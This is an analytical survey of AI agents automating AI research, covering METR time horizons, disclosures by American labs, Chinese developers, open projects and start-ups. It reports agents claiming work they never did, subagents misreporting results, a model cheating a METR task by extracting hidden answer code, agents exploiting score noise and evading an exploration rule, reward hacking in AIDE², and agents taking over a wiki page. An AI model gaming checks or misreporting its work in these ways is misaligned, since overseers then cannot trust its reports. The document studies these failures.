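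The agents in this study were more honest than those in InnovationEval. The researchers found no hidden or invented results in the final papers. Subagents misreported something five times, but the lead agent, which was told to check their work, caught it each time. Agents do not usually seem to be this honest. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

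### METR's time horizons

These studies cover a handful of projects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured progress on a much larger set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

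chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and on 21% of tasks that take 100 hours.

The 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

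*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the time horizons METR measures for AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Even after METR (2026) expanded that set to 228 tasks, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more.

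The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose or fell by a factor of 2.3 when the human times were assumed to be systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

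A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so this affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

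Cheating is making models' time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

It would be a mistake to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of a researcher's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are in the position of a new hire who knows nothing about the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with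 figures from OpenAI and Google for real work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. (How much faster AI makes a developer's work is another matter, and the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

The November update also included tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

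### Why judgement matters

An agent can recover 97% of a performance gap and still write a paper that deserves a 1 out of 6, because a reliable score lets it test bad ideas and discard them. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, two of which are good. If it can test them all and a score identifies the good ones, it will succeed. If it has to commit to one idea without a score and picks at random, it succeeds 2% of the time. If it has fairly good judgement, so that it is ten times as likely to pick any given good idea as any given bad one, it still succeeds only about 17% of the time (20/118).

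InnovationEval doesn't fully fit this account, because its agents had a score and still failed. A score helps only when agents can find improvements large enough to distinguish from noise. The weak-to-strong agents started from a baseline so low that simple ideas tripled it, and each training run took less than two hours. InnovationEval's agents started from a strong baseline, and when they couldn't beat it, they exploited noise in the scores.

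The tests also cover different generations of models:

| Test | Published | Models | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong, Wen, Qiu and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | An automatic score |
| Next step, Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude models up to Mythos Preview | Another Claude |
| Unpublished papers, Kirgis and colleagues | Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the original authors |
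| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5; also GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which knew the answer | A score, plus human checks |
| Time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 | Public models | Mostly automatic checks |

No comparable test of open-ended AI research covers the strongest current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closest, testing them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but the result is only indirect evidence about their ability to develop new models.

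People disagree about how much judgement AI development needs. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues go further and suggest that trying enough different things may replace what looks like research taste. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the agents did not keep trying different things until people assigned them different directions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested.

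Even in Anthropic's view, somebody has to decide what to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without gaming them. METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' work on a similar task.

Judgement may improve with training, as other abilities have. Anthropic points out that models used to fail at explaining jokes and then got good at it. Telling an agent to do better has not worked so far. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to spend longer exploring, but the agents got around the rule. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the failures of earlier runs and improve the agents' instructions. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, repeating one of the faults it was supposed to fix.

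A more promising route is to use AI reviewers as the verifier in reinforcement learning, which would require them to recognise good research as well as bad. The reviewers correctly rejected both of the agents' papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

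## What the large American developers do and disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much research work their own models do. Anthropic counts lines of code and rates tasks, while OpenAI counts hours and dollars, so a bigger number at one company doesn't mean that it has automated more. Google DeepMind has described its practice in outline. Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) have offered little beyond remarks by executives.

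### What the models do

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses Epoch AI's task list to sort the output of the company's coding agents. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs.

OpenAI also looked at how often its researchers asked colleagues for help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. Agents are a likely cause, though better infrastructure could have the same effect. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgement of its own work.

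Claude also does work at Anthropic that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same work. That estimate doesn't measure time saved, because without Claude the company would presumably have left the errors unfixed.

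Google DeepMind's agents seem to do more of the research itself. On the company's podcast in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said that agents now control part of the company's compute. According to *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026), a German summary of the interview, they use it to plan experiments for the next Gemini model and evaluate the results. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agents manage the budgets for these experiments, and that the company hasn't said how much compute they control.

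Musk said in June 2025 that xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite all of human knowledge, correcting errors and filling gaps, and then retrain on the result. This would be a much larger version of the rewriting that DatologyAI did for Arcee. xAI doesn't seem to have reported how far it got. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He did not say which systems these were or what they had improved.

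### Lines of code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its software can't always trace a line to Claude, and other programs automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Another of its figures supports this. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). Engineers now mostly direct and review, so they are unlikely to be typing more code than they did in 2024, and much of the remainder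 probably came from Claude or another program.

The eightfold rise is much weaker evidence of productivity. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, though many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Google and Meta have given company-wide figures, which include many engineers who have no part in training models. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Meta's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's eightfold rise, which counts lines of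 code, starts from 2024 and runs a few months later.

Zuckerberg also predicted in April 2025 that AI would write most of the code for Meta's Llama research within 12 to 18 months. That period ended in October 2026, and Meta doesn't appear to have said whether the prediction came true.

### Hours and dollars

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked.

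An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio comes to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. For a researcher who works five days a week, this is 124 agent-hours over a 168-hour week, or an average of about 0.74 agents running at any time.

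It would be a mistake to read 3.1 as three extra researchers for each human one. An agent that watches a training run all night may log eight hours and find nothing wrong. Another may spend twenty minutes on a bug that would have taken a person all day. A rough conversion would be

researcher-equivalents = 3.1 × u × k

where u is the share of running time that produces work somebody would otherwise have had to do, and k is the number of hours a person would need to match one such hour. If u is 0.5 and k is 4, the agents do the work of 6.2 researchers. If u is 0.05 and k is 2, they do the work of about 0.3. OpenAI's report gives neither number, and the time people spend checking the agents would also have to come off the total.

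The ratio can fall when agents improve. If OpenAI made its models run twice as fast, the agents could finish the same work in about half the time, and the ratio would drop from 3.1 towards 1.55.

OpenAI's researchers use agents unevenly. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of a model's time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, based on the prices an outside customer would pay rather than OpenAI's costs. The top tenth therefore use at least $7,000 and the next four-tenths at least $600, so the average is at least $940 (0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600), over one and a half times the median. The average of 3.1 agent-workdays is probably also well above what a typical researcher uses. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

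Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. But the company's compute also grew a lot over that period, which would let people run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to publicise heavy use. It repeats the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, which argues that more capable models make more work worth paying for.

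### What counts as success

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a model judge whether agents succeed at the tasks that staff give them. At OpenAI, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once.

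Anthropic uses Claude to judge agent sessions, and counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

This difference in rules could greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose agents complete 60 of 100 tasks, and people step in on 33 of the 60. The success rate would be 60% under OpenAI's rule and 27% under Anthropic's, if every intervention was a correction. OpenAI also leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, whereas Anthropic's use of the word "clearly" suggests that it counts them as failures.

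Anthropic's rule therefore seems stricter, and 76% under it is impressive. However, Anthropic's hardest category contains problems without a clear specification, some of which may be quick to solve. OpenAI categorizes tasks by length, so the two companies' hardest tasks may have little in common.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 alongside its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI R&D Claude leads, using Epoch AI's scale. By August, Claude led about 26% of that work (level AL4), up from under 1% in February.

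Claude also did most of the rating, and a model that tends to overrate its own contribution would inflate the index. But any task wrongly promoted to AL4 counts toward the index, which stood below 1% in February, so Claude wrongly promoted fewer than about one task in a hundred that month.

This is reassuring only if the same model rated both months by the same standard, and even then the error could have grown. In February, more of the work may have been far below AL4 and hard to mistake for it. By August, Claude was doing larger chunks of work, and the difference between doing most of a task and leading it is a matter of opinion. If half of the August work was really AL3 and Claude rated a fifth of that half as AL4, the error would account for 10 of the 26 points, which would still leave a large rise.

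Any such percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each, and people lead 74 that take eight hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the hours.

Anthropic published two other measurements with the index, one of which concerns its ability to oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents now hand dozens of tasks to subagents and may come to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Automated checks can help with oversight but miss many problems. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

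The other measurement is how Anthropic divides its compute, which is relevant to whether safety work keeps up with the development of more capable models. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D. An outsider can count chips more easily than judge who led a task. The split between safety and other work is harder to check than the total, because one training run can make a model both safer and more useful.

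Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its October assessment of the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its finding that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, and AP (2026) led its report with that finding.

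### Who decides

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic describes almost the same arrangement, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It says people remain better than models at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

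OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This is only limited evidence of how much of the planning agents do, because the share could stay small even if they took over all of it. A decision to abandon an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for the experiment runs to thousands of lines.

Faisal reports that agents at Google DeepMind decide which experiments to run. OpenAI may actually work differently, or the two companies may define "experiment" differently. Karpathy's small tuning loop also chose its own experiments, but only within limits a person had set. According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu described each generation of Gemini as a hand-built one-off, which suggests that people still make the larger choices.

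### Targets and forecasts

OpenAI has the most definite schedule. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it says its measurements show that it succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so it would be difficult to miss the goal by much. The claim is still plausible. METR's time horizon for public models is 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did days of engineering without help but showed poor judgement, which is roughly what one would expect of an intern.

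OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Humans would still supervise it, so it would not be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

Jack Clark of Anthropic has made a bolder forecast, putting the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast is not a company target. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The two statements are compatible only if people can still oversee a model that does all the work of training the next one.

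Kavukcuoglu gave no date. Recursive self-improvement is still some way off in Schock's summary and still far away in Faisal's. In November Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with recent gains. These statements are consistent if the gains came from models helping to build other models while people remained in charge. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small, measured example of such help. Kavukcuoglu expects there will never be a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, and would instead look at whether people let AI products make decisions for them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when Google had reached artificial general intelligence by that standard.

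### Practice and counting

In the table below, "undisclosed" means that no public figure or statement is known.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | Code, repairs, experiments with a set goal (May 2026) | Code, technical help, monitoring runs (August 2026) | Planning and evaluating some Gemini experiments (November 2026) | Coding (January 2026) | Rewriting training data, as a plan (June 2025) |
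| Scale of use | Over 80% of merged code (May 2026); leads about 26% of AI R&D (August 2026) | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; median use above $600 a day (August 2026) | Part of its compute; share undisclosed (November 2026) | Undisclosed for AI research | Undisclosed |
| Who decides | People choose goals and judge results (May 2026) | People set priorities and decide what to scale, pause or deploy (September 2026) | Agents choose some experiments (November 2026); limits undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
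| Stated goal | No recursive self-improvement without human oversight (December 2026) | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No date given (November 2026) | "Personal superintelligence" (July 2025); no date known | Undisclosed for AI research |
| Source of the figures | Code attribution; ratings mostly by Claude | Usage data covering most agent use; a model judges success | Interview | Statements by executives | Statements by Musk |

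The rows on tasks and decisions suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI work in much the same way. Agents write the code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and people decide what to work on. Most of the apparent differences come from what each company chose to count. Their figures don't show which company, if either, is ahead.

The other three are even harder to place. Meta's and xAI's statements are mostly from 2025, before agents could do much of this work, and both have probably changed how they operate since. Their limited disclosure doesn't show that they automate less.

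A company that reports heavy use of agents may be less open about what goes wrong. Days before OpenAI's September report, evidence emerged that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI could make their figures comparable fairly easily, since both already use Epoch AI's task list. OpenAI could rate how far its agents lead each task, and Anthropic could publish its agents' running time. Both companies have recently published their trends in pretraining loss, the average penalty for predicting text badly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's trend back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's in December. Readers can use these curves to compare how well the companies' models predict text, but a lower loss could come equally from better agents,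 better researchers or more chips.

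## Chinese developers, open projects and start-ups

Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, reported in September 2026 that an agent running on its GLM-5.3 model had helped it move a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. The move took two weeks from the first trial run to carrying all live traffic. Throughput, the amount of work the system handles per second, roughly tripled over that time. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, called this the smallest possible loop of recursive self-improvement, but said the company was still far from the real thing.

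### What Zhipu's agent did

According to Tang, the agent usually got stuck because it couldn't tell why a change had made things worse, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A 20% drop in throughput doesn't identify the faulty part, and a full test of the system took hours, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), a Chinese news report. Zhipu's engineers therefore built quick, narrow checks that the agent could run at any time. These show whether a calculation is correct, where the time goes, and which option is fastest under given conditions. SDPO applies a similar idea to training, on the premise that a model learns more from an error message than from a score alone.

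爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026), a fuller Chinese account, describes three of the agent's fixes:

- The system splits very long inputs across chips and merges the partial results one after another. Small rounding errors built up with each merge. The agent compared different ways of running the same calculation, traced the errors to the merging step, and corrected it.
- Data transfers between machines were supposed to overlap with other work, but a piece of code never released a lock that the transfers needed. Fixing this cut the overhead from over 30% to under 1%.
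- One kernel did the same calculation four times. The agent reorganized it and made it 1.71 times as fast, using ideas it had picked up from public code, including DeepSeek's.

These fixes explain only part of the tripling. If the transfers added 30% to the running time, removing nearly all of that made the system about 1.3 times as fast (1.30/1.01), but only in the settings where the problem arose. If the kernel took a tenth of the running time, speeding it up made the whole system about 4% faster. Much of the rest presumably came from larger design changes that 爱范儿 credits to Zhipu's team, such as storing data at lower precision and recomputing some of it to save memory.

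It is also unclear how much of the work the agent did. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news site, says it did most of it, while 爱范儿 credits the agent with analysing bottlenecks, proposing solutions and making some of the code changes. People set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change. Zhipu gave no comparison with engineers working alone. The work also started from a first version on chips with immature software, which probably left a lot of easy savings, as in Anthropic's speed-up test. But Zhipu says the cost per token ended up close to that of mainstream NVIDIA chips, and a slow starting point can't explain that.

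A faster service can free chips for research, but it doesn't by itself make the next model smarter. Zhipu also hopes to reuse the jobs its agents complete, together with the checks, as training tasks for later models.

### "Fully Self Training"

Zhipu plans to train GLM-6.0 in environments built by the previous GLM, according to a stock exchange filing described in 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. It also plans to have models generate and filter training data and help optimize the systems they run on. Zhipu calls this "Fully Self Training", although people would still spot-check the data under the plan.

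The filing accompanied a fundraising of about HK$39 billion (US$5 billion). Of that money, 60% covers recursive self-improvement, ordinary development of the next model, and the chips for training and serving it. Some reports wrongly said the whole 60% would go to recursive self-improvement.

Parts of the plan already exist. For GLM-5.3, a separate "judge agent" checked that tasks were solvable before the model trained on them, according to SiliconANGLE. In an earlier test, GLM-5.1 spent more than 600 rounds speeding up a search program, and The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that the model changed its approach six times. Around round 90, it stopped searching all the data and began grouping similar items first. The program reached 21,500 queries per second, about six times the previous best, which Claude Opus 4.6 had set. But Opus had only 50 rounds,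 so the result is better evidence of what long runs can achieve than of which model is better.

According to National Business Daily (2026), Tang thinks the hardest problem is whether a model can judge for itself when to stop and when to correct itself. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar problem, as they gave up on good questions too early. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), a Chinese commentary, notes that no company claims to have achieved full self-training, and that people first set the goals and limits in every current version.

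### MiniMax's M2.7

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, described M2.7 as its first model to take a deep part in its own development. In the reinforcement learning team, a researcher first discusses an idea with an agent. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares the data, launches the experiment and monitors it, reading logs and fixing bugs. The researcher steps in for critical decisions. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30–50% of this workflow.

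It doesn't say what the percentage counts. If the percentage is a share of working time, and the agent's part took no time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times. If it is a share of steps, the speed-up could be much smaller, because launching a job and deciding what the results mean would each count as one step, however long they take.

MiniMax also had M2.7 improve a coding agent's harness without human help. For over 100 rounds, M2.7 analysed failures, changed the code, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change. It found better sampling settings, wrote more specific instructions, and added a check for when the agent was repeating the same steps. Scores on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. This tuning loop left the model's weights unchanged. MiniMax reports no results on tests that the loop hadn't used, so some of the gain may be the kind of overfitting that RRSI was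 designed to limit.

A third experiment used a public benchmark, which makes it easier to compare with other work. M2.7 entered 22 machine learning competitions, with 24 hours per trial to improve its entries. After each round it wrote itself a note and criticised its own results. Over three trials it won medals in an average of 66.6% of the competitions, compared with 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for GPT-5.4. The gap to Opus is two competitions out of 22. This shows that M2.7 was good at machine learning engineering for its time, but not that it had become better at improving itself.

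According to 证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, admitted that the company's next-generation model, M3, had fallen short of expectations and said that the company had internally given its successor, M4, a score of 50. M3's shortfall is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-improvement at MiniMax was already compounding, though it doesn't prove that the methods failed, since M3 might have been worse without them.

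### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

The other leading Chinese developers have reported mostly on data and training, and much less on how their researchers work. The main examples are DeepSeek's training tasks based on staff use, Moonshot's distillation of specialist teacher models, and the questions and coding sessions that Alibaba's Qwen models write for other Qwen models. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's figures do not isolate the models' contribution.

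Alibaba has also promoted longer autonomous work. In a May 2026 headline, National Business Daily announced Qwen3.7-Max with "35 hours" of autonomous evolution by an agent. The length of a run alone is weak evidence, since one agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues spent most of a week defending a mistaken conclusion.

As far as the published accounts show, people at all three companies still choose what to train and which results to trust. None of the three companies gives a figure comparable to Anthropic's 26% or MiniMax's 30–50%.

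### Do chip shortages change the methods?

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and demand for AI computing has grown much faster than supply. 虎嗅网's *偷传数据”风波背后，智谱30亿ARR成色几何？* (2026) cites a Chinese research institute's figures showing that demand in the first quarter of 2026 was 417% higher than a year earlier, while effective supply was 128% higher, so the ratio of demand to supply more than doubled. When Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, usage rose tenfold. The company ran out of capacity in about a week and had to stop selling its main coding subscription.

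A company in this position has a reason to train one large base model and keep improving it for as long as possible. Zhipu finished a base model with about 745 billion parameters in January and used it for GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, and the main difference is that it had more post-training. It completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 on Zhipu's own coding test.

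Methods that keep chips busy are also more valuable when chips are scarce. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a training step can't begin until every attempt in the batch has finished. Suppose eight chips each run one attempt, and seven attempts take 10 minutes while the eighth takes an hour. The chips are busy for 130 of 480 chip-minutes, or 27% of the time. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that separates generating attempts from training on them, so chips don't have to wait for the slowest attempt. This matters most for agents, whose attempts vary greatly in length.

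The shortage may also have influenced which job Zhipu gave its agent. NVIDIA's chips come with software that many engineers have refined over the years. Zhipu's engineers found that the Chinese chips lacked some kernels, and the documentation was so poor that they often had to guess. An agent that can write and test kernels is more useful on the Chinese chips, because it does work that has already been done for users of NVIDIA chips.

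But chips are only part of the explanation. Tang gave other reasons for not building a bigger model. Chinese developers generally train on 30–50 trillion tokens, and he thought that adding parameters without more data would help little and that post-training could still improve a lot. American developers have larger budgets but much the same incentives. Google used AlphaEvolve to tune its kernels despite having far more chips, and distillation and asynchronous training are common everywhere.

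Chinese developers still build large models despite the shortage of computing power. MiniMax's M2.7 had 229 billion parameters, and its M4 has 2.74 trillion, twelve times as many. MiniMax subtitled its announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints". M4 limits computation by using only 66 billion parameters, 2.4% of the total, for each token. Zhipu says that its base model limits what post-training can achieve, and it is already training a larger one. The shortage seems to affect how long a company waits between base models more than whether it builds them.

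It also affects some companies much more than others. 虎嗅网 puts Alibaba's planned investment at well over 380 billion yuan, compared with about 30 billion for Zhipu's planned computing capacity. Methods that Zhipu uses to save chips may be less attractive to Alibaba.

### Fully open projects

Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek let anyone download many of their models, but an outsider can't repeat the training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases much more with its Olmo models, including the training data, the code and versions saved during training. The six K2-Horizon models are also fully open.

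A researcher can search the training data for a test question to see whether the model was trained on it. With the saved versions of the model, the researcher can find out when a skill appeared, or restart training partway through with one thing changed. That kind of experiment could show how much model-written data helps.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why access to pretraining data matters. The researchers trained a Qwen mathematics model with reinforcement learning using random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards gave Olmo and Llama models no comparable gain. So the method had mostly brought out something Qwen had already learned in pretraining, and anyone who tested a new training method only on Qwen could easily have credited the method for the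 gain. Outsiders can examine Olmo's pretraining data, but Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's, so they can't check exactly what Qwen had learned.

Other researchers have used Olmo to check claims based on different models. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO's gains disappeared on new problems. The largest drop was in an Olmo model, which made the failure less likely to be specific to Qwen. That test needed only the finished model. Researchers repeat whole training runs much less often because of the cost. Ai2 estimated that the chip time for its largest Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million, so most outside studies repeat or vary a single stage.

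Even a fully open model can depend on data that outsiders can't inspect. Some of Olmo 3's reasoning examples were generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone can inspect those examples, but not the data used to train the models that generated them.

### Start-ups devoted to automated research

Intology and Weco sell software that makes existing models better at research, so they don't need to train a frontier model. Both have published results.

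Intology's Locus raised Claude Opus 5's score on PostTrainBench by more than ten points, and the result has unusually good outside support. Intology says, in a statement quoted by Clark, that the benchmark's creators verified the result and checked it for cheating and leaked test questions. The results from a version of the test with more computing power are harder to interpret. Locus scored 51.6% on that version, Claude Opus 4.8 44.3% and GLM-5.2 42.7%. Opus 4.8 had scored 32.9% on the standard test, so the extra computing power seems to have helped it about as much as Locus helped Opus 5.

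Intology also says that Locus trained a model for Bubble, whose software lets people build apps without coding, and that the model had 2.8 times lower error and 105 times lower cost. A small model built for one narrow job is often much cheaper than a general one, so the cost figure needn't reflect exceptional research ability. The model's daily use is more interesting, because a paying customer had reason to check that it worked.

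Weco's AIDE² comes closer to compounding self-improvement. A research agent studies its own code, proposes a change, and tries the new version on AI research tasks. If the new version does better on hidden tests, it replaces the old one and looks for the next change. In eight days the agent found seven improvements to how it searches for ideas, what it remembers and how it manages long records. They also helped with very different tasks, such as weather prediction. On another set of tasks, the share of runs with reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, Huxiu reports, although the process did not select for honesty.

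A rate of 32% is still high for an agent that people might leave unattended for a week. The underlying model never changed, so Huxiu places AIDE² at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the level at which a system modifies its own tools and workflow. These results measure how well the final agent does research, not how well it makes further improvements.

Recursive Superintelligence, co-founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher, has the broader aim of building AI that improves itself with little human help. It has reportedly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, which is evidence of what investors expect but not much evidence of whether the method works. Intology's largest test used chip time worth roughly $10,000 or more, so a start-up can produce a useful result in this field with very little money.

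### Scale, method and checking

| | Scale | What the model improved | Reported gain | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Over 100,000 chips | The system that serves it | About 3 times the throughput | One fix, in a public code library |
| MiniMax | Over 100 rounds | A coding agent's harness | 30% on internal tests | The model, but not the internal tests |
| Ai2 | About $2.75 million for Olmo 3's largest model | Models wrote some training data | No separate figure for the models' help | Data, code and saved versions |
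| Intology | 10 hours on one chip; over 4,000 chip-hours in the larger test | Small models | 34.1% to 44.7% on PostTrainBench | The benchmark's creators verified the score |
| Weco | Eight days | Its own research agent | Seven improvements | Scores on public benchmarks |

The best-checked results come from small experiments. Zhipu's threefold gain, on by far the largest system here, is among the hardest to verify, partly because nobody outside the company has 100,000 of the same chips. Zhipu could still publish the agent's logs, or let a few engineers attempt the same fixes without the agent. Outsiders can read and run the code for Zhipu's rounding fix, which went into Flash Linear Attention, a public library that other developers use.

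## How much automation speeds up AI progress

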